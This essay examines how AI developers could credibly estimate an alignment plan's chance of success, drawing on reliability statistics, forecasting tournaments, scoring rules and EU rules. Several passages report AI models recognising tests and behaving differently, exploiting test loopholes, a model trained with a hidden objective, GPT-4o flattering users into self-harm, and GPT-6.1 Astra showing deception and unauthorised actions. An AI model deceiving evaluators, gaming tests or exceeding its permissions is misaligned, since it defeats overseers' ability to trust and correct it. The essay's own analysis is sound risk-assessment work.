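Testing can provide evidence that doesn't depend on a theory of how the machine works, but showing that a failure is rare takes a great many trials. If a machine fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Russell's standard would therefore take about 300 million failure-free years to confirm. If one trial fails, an engineer needs about 4.7/*p* trials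 instead.

To support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 in this way, NASA would have needed 300,000 safe flights, or one a day for more than 800 years. Its 24 safe flights before *Challenger* ruled out only a risk above about 1 in 8, so they were consistent with both the managers' figure and the 1 in 9 that NASA later estimated.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied similar reasoning to software in a 1993 paper on ultra-high reliability. Rules for airliners required that critical flight systems fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, and still 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if someone with no other information sees a program run for some time without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of running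 that long again.

They thought other evidence, such as a careful development process or a good record with similar software, didn't close the gap. They didn't think having separate teams write several versions of a program closed it either, because in experiments the teams tended to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. They concluded that nobody could confirm such extreme reliability before the software went into use.

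### From tested systems to stronger ones

AI developers can run far more trials than NASA could. They can afford to run three million automated tests of a language model, and if it passes them all, the rule of three puts its failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to the tested system, and only if the tests match the conditions in which the developer will use it.

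*Challenger* launched at an air temperature of 36 degrees Fahrenheit (about 2 °C), 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any earlier launch, and the rubber rings sealed poorly in the cold. The earlier flights were evidence only of how the Shuttle performed in warmer weather.

AI models also change from one version to the next. A model too weak to break out of its computer system will pass every test for escape, whatever its goals are, but a stronger successor with the same goals might fail. Developers can't safely reproduce the situation that matters most, in which a system could take control and keep it, because a failed trial would itself be the catastrophe. Current models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently when they do.

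The formula for flawed arguments can include the doubt about whether a test result carries over to a new model. Suppose a developer has shown that its current model fails less than once in a million uses, but there is a 5 percent chance that this result doesn't carry over to the next model. If it doesn't, the next model has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. The total risk for the next model is then about 1 in 200, and running another three million tests on the current model would hardly change it.

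## Objections to giving any number

Many people object to any numerical estimate of an alignment plan's chances, however careful. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), no scientific method can give the odds of human extinction from AI, though insiders usually offer a guess anyway, called p(doom). Most such objections are about p(doom), and some apply less well to a plan's chance of success.

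### Probabilities without frequencies or a theory

The oldest objection comes from two economists who published books on probability in 1921. Frank Knight used "risk" for situations where people can calculate the odds, as with dice, or count them from past cases, as fire insurers do. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual for either method, and economists now call this Knightian uncertainty. John Maynard Keynes argued that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that people can't even rank some pairs of them. In 1937 he wrote that "we simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in 20 years' time.

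The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about AI in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. It has roughly these steps:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to them.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past cases, by deriving it from a reliable model, or by pointing to a good forecasting record.
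3. No past event is similar enough to human extinction from AI.
4. Nobody has a reliable model of how it would happen.
5. No forecasting record shows skill at predicting events like this.
6. Governments should therefore not base policy on these probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids. People have observed thousands of small impacts, so scientists can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones and estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with events such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system.

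An alignment plan has more precedent than human extinction, since the records of other projects are some guide to whether it will be ready in time. The lack of precedent is a much stronger objection to estimating whether the plan would work once ready, because nobody has past cases or a tested theory of what works on a superhuman system.

The fifth step rests partly on a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster gets the better score. So a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers enormously and nobody could tell from their record.

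This result matters less for a success probability of, say, 70 percent, because about 35 forecasts are usually enough to distinguish a forecaster whose "70 percent" events happen 70 percent of the time from one whose "70 percent" events happen half the time. But Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument for the same step does apply. Few people would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year, because skill at predicting elections probably doesn't carry over to aliens. It may not carry over to superhuman AI either.

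The usual reply, from decision theory, is that a company's decision whether to build the system implies something about the odds. Suppose the company thinks that failure would be nine times as bad as success would be good, compared with not building. If *p* is the chance of success, building is worthwhile only if *p* is more than 9 × (1 − *p*), which means that *p* must be above 90 percent. A company that goes ahead is acting as if its plan has at least that chance, even if it never writes a number down. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved more generally that anyone whose choices follow certain rules of consistency chooses as if they had a probability for every event. Even Keynes accepted that people have to act, and that they then behave as though they had done the calculation.

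Not everyone follows Savage's rules, though. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they expect more than 30. No single probability of drawing black fits both choices. Some decision theorists call this pattern a mistake, and others think it reasonable to avoid unknown odds.

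The reply is also weaker than it seems, because acting as if the chance is above 90 percent doesn't give the company a good reason to believe it. But the objection then shows only that a company can have a number without good reason to trust it. That seems too weak a reason to give no number, since a company that states its number at least lets other people ask where it came from.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about governments, and they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. They don't object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions or claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless. A company that exposes everyone to a risk arguably owes them a justification too, and "nobody can know the odds" would be a poor one.

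In 2025, they added in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that a policy's consequences are also uncertain, and that it is sometimes unclear even whether the policy will help or harm. They recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them are wrong. Their May 2026 essay for the institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, argues for making society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals and power grids defend themselves against cyberattacks, and gives no probability of catastrophe.

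Governments can often find policies like that. A developer deciding whether to build superhuman AI has a harder time, because building it could be disastrous if the pessimists are right, and not building it could mean losing enormous benefits if the optimists are right. A reader of the 2024 essay also commented that the uncertainty applies to arguments against restricting AI too. If nobody can estimate these risks, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase them.

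### Choices that nobody has made yet

The scientist Michael Nielsen takes the danger from superintelligent AI seriously but refuses to give a p(doom). In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he argues that people can make choices that lead almost inevitably to disaster or choices that make it extremely unlikely. A single probability hides this and can make the outcome seem beyond anyone's control. Nielsen became frustrated after routinely hearing people at AI companies talk about p(doom) as if their own decisions made no difference. He calls p(doom) a "conceptual hazard", meaning that merely using the concept can lead people into mistakes.

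Part of this is a psychological claim based on what Nielsen has heard in conversation. The logical part is harder to dismiss. Suppose a company's plan has a 60 percent chance of working if it delays its next model by a year and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. If outsiders think a delay has a 30 percent chance of happening, their overall estimate is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30, or 39 percent. That figure is useful to an insurer, who can't control what the company does, but nearly useless to the company's chief executive, who needs to know that delaying would double the plan's chances.

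The obvious remedy is to publish the 60 and the 30 instead of the 39. Ryan Greenblatt's estimates for different levels of political will work this way, and forecasters now often give answers that depend on a condition. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked a panel of AI experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these median answers:

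| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Averaging the two rows would hide a fivefold difference in the risk by 2100. But one company can't choose the speed of AI progress, so a developer can't use the table to decide what to do.

Conditional estimates can also mislead. A company is most likely to delay a model when its tests go badly, so plans might fail more often in futures with a delay than in futures without one, even if delaying always helps. Someone who asks "How likely is success if the company delays?" may get an answer that reflects the bad tests. The question should be how likely success would be if the company delayed regardless of the test results.

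Forecasters can struggle to say what a plan's chances would be if people had not made the choices being evaluated. Another commenter on the AI as Normal Technology essay pointed out that asteroids have a natural baseline, the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product people want to buy. To set one, a forecaster would have to imagine a company that improves its AI without trying to make it do what its users ask.

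Publishing an estimate can change the outcome too. Nielsen notes that a really convincing argument that disaster is coming would probably prevent it. If someone had shown in the 1930s that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. Similarly, if a developer published a 30 percent chance of success, regulators might stop its plan. That wouldn't make the estimate wrong, provided the developer had stated it as the chance of success *if the plan goes ahead*.

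Conditioning the estimate on particular decisions answers most of the objection, but it can require many estimates. Three decisions with three options each give 27 combinations, and nobody will estimate all of them carefully. A company would have to choose a few that matter, and it could choose the ones that make its plan look good.

### Experts who don't converge

If the evidence supported a particular number, people who studied the same evidence and heard each other's arguments should move toward it. They mostly didn't when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting events such as elections and wars. They spent months trying to persuade one another, and the organisers paid them for doing it well.

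At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. Few people changed their minds. The AI as Normal Technology essay treats this as evidence that the numbers mainly reflect what people believed before they arrived.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, 11 worried about AI and 11 sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's from 25 to 20 percent. Each group could summarise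 the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between their estimates.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

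The institute had picked people because they disagreed, which makes the lack of agreement less surprising. Much of the gap also came from different views about timing. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worriers gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worriers 40 percent, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So the sceptics' 0.12 percent partly reflects doubts that AI will be in a position to take over this century, and doesn't measure their confidence in alignment plans.

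The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from the 2022 forecasts whose answers are now known. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. This counts somewhat against the sceptics' view of how fast AI is moving.

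But it doesn't show who is right about catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

Experts and superforecasters do agree on some nearer-term questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Both groups gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Both groups may still be wrong, as they were about the speed of AI progress.

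Disagreement is a good reason to distrust any single expert's number, but some decisions don't depend on who is right. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent by 2100 is about 1 in 64,000 a year. If most of that comes from loss of control, even their estimate is more than 1,500 times Stuart Russell's limit of one in a hundred million a year.

### False precision

Another objection is that numbers look more exact than the thinking behind them. People are used to probabilities that usually come from measurement or calculation, so they may trust "a 70 percent chance" more than "we think it will probably work", even if both come from the same guess. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They mention Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only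 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their p(doom) were about a thousand times lower.

If a regulator requires a 90 percent chance that a plan will work, a developer may find a way to produce an estimate above that threshold. The estimate may also reassure customers who have no reason to trust it.

Words are worse than numbers in at least one respect, because they can hide disagreement. In March 1951, Sherman Kent's office at the CIA produced an intelligence estimate which said that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Kent what odds he meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had understood something much lower. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the colleagues who had agreed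 to the wording, and found that they had, without noticing, meant anything from 20 to 80 percent.

Kent proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", accused him of giving ordinary language a precision it didn't have. In *War and Chance*, a review of a book by Jeffrey Friedman, Heard (2019) writes that the poets believed uncertain judgments needed everything the English language could offer. A survey for the CIA, reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, partly supported both sides. It found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and its close equivalents but much disagreement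 about other expressions.

Vague words are also easier to game than numbers. A developer that claims a "strong chance" of success can never be shown to be overconfident, whereas one that repeatedly gives smaller projects a 90 percent chance and succeeds half of the time can. But Khan's 15 percent shows that numbers don't remove every misunderstanding. A listener can know exactly what probability a speaker has in mind and still not know whether to find it alarming.

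Kent made one exception that fits Knight's view quite well. When something was important but nobody could estimate its odds, he wanted analysts to call it "possible", with no adjective, and hoped readers would prepare for it. A developer could honestly call its plan's success "possible" too, but the same is true of almost any plan, including very bad ones.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A forecaster can give a range instead of a single number or no number at all. Philosophers and statisticians call this imprecise probability. Someone who gives a plan a 10 to 60 percent chance of working would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the plan succeeds, and would sell that ticket for 60 cents or more. Between those prices, they would neither buy nor sell.

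A wide range can settle a decision. The company that thought failure would be nine times as bad as success would be good should go ahead only if its plan has more than a 90 percent chance of working. Every value from 10 to 60 percent is below that, so the company should not go ahead, and its experts don't need to agree on whether the true figure is 20 or 50 percent.

The same range doesn't determine whether to choose this plan or another that everyone agrees has a 30 percent chance of working. A cautious company might compare the worst cases and choose the 30 percent plan over one whose chance could be as low as 10 percent. A company that used the middle of the range, 35 percent, would choose the uncertain plan. Comparing worst cases would also explain the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn, which might contain no black balls. If the company has time, it would probably do better to pay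 for research that narrows the range.

A range has the same problem of precision at its two ends, because a critic can ask why the lower limit is 10 percent and not 5. A company can also use a wide range to avoid being held to its estimate. If it publishes a range of 5 to 95 percent, almost nothing that happens will show that it was wrong.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes a different pair of numbers, *belief* and *plausibility*. His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief is how far the evidence supports a star, which is one side in six. Plausibility is how far the evidence leaves a star possible, which is four sides in six, because all three unseen sides might have one. The gap between the two shows how much the person doesn't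 know. Someone who went only by the sides they had seen would instead give a single probability of one in three.

Lohn applies this to the sceptics and worriers, whose starting estimates of 0.1 and 25 percent differ by a factor of 250. In principle, he shows, both groups could think that the evidence *for* catastrophe is equally weak:

| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
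|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Worriers | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

The probability of catastrophe here is the evidence for it divided by all the evidence, for and against. On these figures, the groups would disagree only about how much evidence there is that things will go well. This is only an example, because nobody asked the participants how ignorant they thought they were.

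The result also depends heavily on how an analyst treats ignorance. Another common method splits it equally between the two outcomes. With the figures in the table, that would give the sceptics about 25 percent and the worriers about 50, so they would differ by a factor of two instead of 250. The treatment of ignorance also matters when combining experts. Lohn takes two experts who are 15 and 20 percent sure of a catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32 percent. If they instead assign the rest to safe outcomes, it is 3 or 4 percent, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn acknowledges this as an important shortcoming and warns that belief and plausibility aren't always lower and upper limits on a probability.

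His practical suggestion is easier to accept than his arithmetic. He wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and separately how strong the evidence is that it won't. A developer could answer both questions about its plan. If a company says it has no evidence that its plan would fail, that is much less impressive when it also has hardly any evidence that the plan would work.

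### Ranking plans without absolute numbers

A company that only has to choose between two plans may not need to know how likely either is to work. If one plan is the same as the other plus a safeguard that can't do any harm, it is at least as good.

Comparisons can be reliable even when the plans differ more than this. Suppose that two plans both depend on detecting deception in a superhuman AI, and that the chance that detection is possible, *q*, is somewhere between 20 and 75 percent. If it is possible, the first plan works half of the time and the second 80 percent of the time. Neither works without it. The first plan's chance of success is 0.5*q*, or 10 to 37.5 percent, and the second's is 0.8*q*, or 16 to 60 percent. The second plan is better for every value of *q*, but the ranges alone don't show this because they overlap.

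The ranking is not enough to choose between the plans if the better one has a greater drawback, such as a year's delay. The second plan's advantage is 0.3*q*, which could be anything from 6 to 22.5 percentage points, and the company might accept the delay for 22 points but not for 6. The company also can't tell from a ranking whether to use either plan. If it needs a 90 percent chance before going ahead, it should reject both.

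Ranking plans is also much harder when they share no important assumption. One plan might depend on a new way of reading a model's internal workings, and another on governments enforcing a treaty. These uncertainties don't cancel out when comparing the plans. Keynes said that people can't rank some probabilities at all, and this may be the kind of case he had in mind.

### Distrust of long arguments

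In the 2023 debate, the worriers were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help predict the future. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the worriers couldn't avoid such arguments, since people who predict a break with history have to explain why past patterns won't continue. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them.

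If that is right, it counts against both confident pessimism and confident optimism. The argument that alignment will almost certainly fail because advanced systems will develop the wrong goals, hide them and resist correction has several untested steps, and so does the argument that layers of monitoring will almost certainly catch any system that tries to do this. Nielsen thinks the obstacles to a good argument about superintelligence affect both sides. For instance, people can't describe in detail a strategy that only something much smarter than them could think of, so it is equally hard to show that such a strategy exists and that a defence would stop it.

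Nielsen also sees "a type of hubris in pessimism", because people easily confuse not knowing a solution with there being none. In the 1970s and 1980s many people expected population growth to cause disaster, but urbanisation, birth control and better food production largely prevented it. Nielsen doesn't conclude that AI will turn out the same way. He had hoped for decades that unexpected progress would make his worries about AI obsolete, but by 2023 he thought the problem was rapidly getting worse.

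The correction for possibly flawed arguments works the same way for optimistic and pessimistic ones. If someone would otherwise give a plan a 40 percent chance, giving half weight to an argument for 95 percent raises their estimate to about 68 percent, and giving half weight to an argument for 5 percent lowers it to about 23 percent. But the correction doesn't explain where the 40 percent came from. Participants in the 2023 debate also disagreed about starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worriers started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

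## What would make a developer's estimate credible

A developer that published a success probability would still have to give people who don't trust it a reason to take the number seriously. It could help to define the event precisely enough for a stranger to check, publish the assumptions, use estimators who gain nothing from the answer, and show a scored record on earlier questions. The evidence is better for some of these measures than for others.

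### A precise event and published assumptions

A developer's forecast should be specific enough that two people who disagree about AI could look at the same facts afterwards and agree on whether the event happened. "The model stayed aligned" is too vague. "No copy of the model ran outside the company's computers before 31 December 2030" is nearly specific enough, though someone would have to decide whether a copy stolen by a rival counts. The developer should also state the forecast's conditions, such as whether the company delays its next model.

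The case for publishing the assumptions behind an estimate comes mostly from history. Outsiders found flaws in the New York collider's safety argument and in the Reactor Safety Study because they could read the reasoning. Nobody can read the reasoning behind Max Tegmark's estimate of 90 percent. But critics who find flaws can't always correct the number, as the reactor study's reviewers found.

### Scoring forecasts

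The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most common score for probability forecasts in 1950. Count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the forecast, square the difference, and average the results. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Here are invented forecasts for three milestones:

| Milestone | Happened? | Developer | Outsider |
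|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 60% |
| B | No | 80% | 40% |
| C | Yes | 70% | 60% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.247** | **0.160** |

The developer was right about A and C but scored barely better than someone who said 50 percent every time, because its confident miss on B added a penalty of 0.64 before averaging.

The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is

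(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term depends on what the forecaster states, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. But a company cares about more than its score. If it believes the chance is 50 percent and says 80, the overstatement adds 0.09 to its expected penalty, which may seem small compared with the benefit of easier fundraising.

Weather forecasters are the best evidence that regular feedback and good calibration go together. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that American forecasters' rain probabilities closely matched how often it rained. But those forecasters learn within a day or so whether it rained, while a developer may have only a few safety milestones a year. The developer also chooses the milestones, so it can pick easy ones, and it can meet a hard one by quietly lowering the standard. Outsiders should therefore forecast the same milestones, and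 someone outside the company should judge the results.

### Company targets as forecasts

Developers already publish dated targets, and anyone can attach a probability to one. The best-known safety target is Dario Amodei's goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. "By 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. The goal also doesn't list the problems or set a required detection rate, so nobody can score it as written.

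Indirect evidence suggests that Anthropic doesn't yet have a tool that can find most problems by looking inside a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by the evaluation group Apollo Research. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought the results could not be reliable evidence of alignment. Such a tool should have helped with this. But the evidence is weak, because Apollo was studying the model's behaviour, and interpretability may have improved since.

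Anthropic has run an experiment that could become a proper test. In 2025 its researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A measurable version of Amodei's target might require auditors to find 36 of 40 planted faults without raising many false alarms on clean models. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves, so passing would not quite show that interpretability detects "most model problems".

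OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve superintelligence alignment. The original team no longer exists, but other people could still meet the goal, so a strict scorer would not yet count it as missed. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also set capability targets of an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first date has passed, and whether OpenAI met it depends on what counts as an intern. It is still useful to compare the two kinds of target, because a company that meets its capability targets and misses its safety targets is less likely to have its alignment method ready in time.

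### Weighting experts by their answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to combine experts' estimates, giving more weight to experts who have shown they know the limits of their knowledge. Engineers and scientists have used it to assess the risks of nuclear accidents, volcanoes and many other hazards.

1. Each expert answers a set of test questions, often 10 or more, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will. For each quantity, they give a middle value and a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the answer.
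2. The organiser scores each expert's accuracy, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.
3. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be accurate by giving ranges so wide that they say nothing.
4. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if accuracy falls below a cutoff.
5. The organiser uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the real question.

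With *N* questions, the accuracy score is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*).

The sum covers four regions: below the range, its lower half, its upper half, and above it. The *p* values are the shares of answers that should fall in each region (5, 45, 45 and 5 percent), and the *s* values are the shares that did.

Suppose there are 20 questions. An expert whose ranges miss the answer twice, once on each side, with the other 18 answers split 8 and 10, scores 0.97. An expert who misses four times, twice on each side, scores 0.62. An expert who misses 11 times, 6 on one side and 5 on the other, scores about 0.00001, which is too low for narrow ranges to make up for.

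Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. It beat a simple average of the experts in 32 of them when judged on the questions that had set the weights. Because this test favors the method, they also set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and judged the result on the rest. The method then beat the simple average in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies accuracy by narrowness, but the simple average did better on accuracy alone. Robert Clemen had earlier tested the method on held-out questions from 14 studies and found no clear advantage for the weights.

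So the method usually gives more precise but somewhat less well-calibrated answers. That may be a good trade for someone deciding how high to build a flood wall, but it is less attractive for an alignment plan, where the worry is an outcome outside everyone's estimated range.

If a panel's members were weighted by their accuracy on test questions about AI, those questions would have to concern things people can check soon, such as benchmark results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on questions like these was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk. If that also holds for a new panel, reweighting its members would change the average estimate little. The test could still remove people who are badly overconfident.

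### People who gain nothing from the answer

The strongest evidence on conflicts of interest comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

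A developer's employees have a similar conflict if their shares gain value when a model launches, and a reviewer it hires may hope for more work. Campaigners can have the opposite bias. The Gujarat results suggest that a third party should choose the estimators and pay them the same whatever they conclude. But pollution auditors can measure what comes out of a chimney, and rechecking their measurements caught those who lied. Nobody can recheck an estimate that a plan has a 30 percent chance of working in 2030, so changing who pays would probably help less.

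*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 safety measures. Depending on the risk, between 62 and 87 percent agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective, but these are opinions, not measurements of what audits achieve. Companies also worry that outside review could lead to leaks. Casper and Mindermann describe a possible remedy in which the reviewer can't see the model's parameters and the company can't see exactly which tests the reviewer runs. They say that suitable methods exist but that companies haven't widely adopted them.

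Teams can also question their own plans with a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which members imagine that the project has already failed and write down why. Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an outcome has already happened makes people 30 percent better at identifying the reasons for it. The 1989 study behind that claim, by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues, found that people gave more reasons when they treated an outcome as certain, but it didn't check whether the reasons were right. In a 2010 experiment with 178 people, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem lowered confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than other methods, such as listing pros and cons.

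Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Newby-Clark and colleagues found that students stayed hopeful even after imagining a disaster. A premortem may therefore be more useful for finding faults the team can fix than for correcting its estimate. It takes perhaps an afternoon, so this limitation is hardly a reason to skip it.

### What the rules ask for

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign must analyse every "systemic risk" from their most capable models, including loss of control. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, this includes assessing the probability and severity of each risk. However, Measure 3.4 of the code allows qualitative answers, so a company can write "unlikely" instead of giving a figure such as 2 percent.

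The estimate also covers the risks from only one model, which the company assesses at least before putting it on the market. A company could comply fully without estimating the chance that its plan to manage later, superhuman systems will work.

A less noticed clause in the Code of Practice may be more useful to forecasters. For each risk it divides into tiers, a company has to state when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The EU's AI Office receives these forecasts unredacted, so it could score them as the dates pass and learn which companies are well calibrated about their own progress.

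One example of compliance is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the European code and a California transparency law. OpenAI says it estimates the "severity and probability of harm" from loss of control. The published tiers describe what a model can do, such as reliably evading detection across a variety of tests in the middle tier, but don't give the chance that it would do so. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment".

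Scientific reviews suggest why regulators haven't asked for more. Casper and Mindermann, whose report draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, call loss-of-control assessment "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers can now measure some of the relevant abilities, such as whether a system can copy itself or resist shutdown, but a test of one ability doesn't show that the system could escape control. Tests also tend to understate the danger, because a model could behave worse than testers observe. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests failed to detect that a version of GPT-4o was flattering users to the point of endorsing unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

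The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. It also reports that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most risk management remains voluntary. The report does not give regulators a method for turning test results into a trustworthy probability of losing control of AI.

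### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It persisted more with its tasks but was also more likely to do things nobody had authorised. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), Jain said it showed high levels of deception. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after AI agents exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission.

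Neither account mentions a probability that the model would cause harm or that the company could fix it. OpenAI evidently didn't need to publish one to make what looks like a good decision. A pass mark is enough when tests can detect the fault. When a system might hide its faults, a company also has to estimate how often the tests miss something, so that it can judge how far to trust a pass.

Retesting makes it harder to give a credible estimate. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the model's failings. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 50 days after shelving Astra. Suppose a developer's tests catch a faulty version 80 percent of the time. If the developer tested five versions without fixing the fault, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, assuming that the tests' misses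 are independent. The developer could guard against this by holding some tests back until the end and publishing how many versions it tried.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Companies that sign the European code specify their own criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether a model meets them, and decide whether to proceed, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, executives can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

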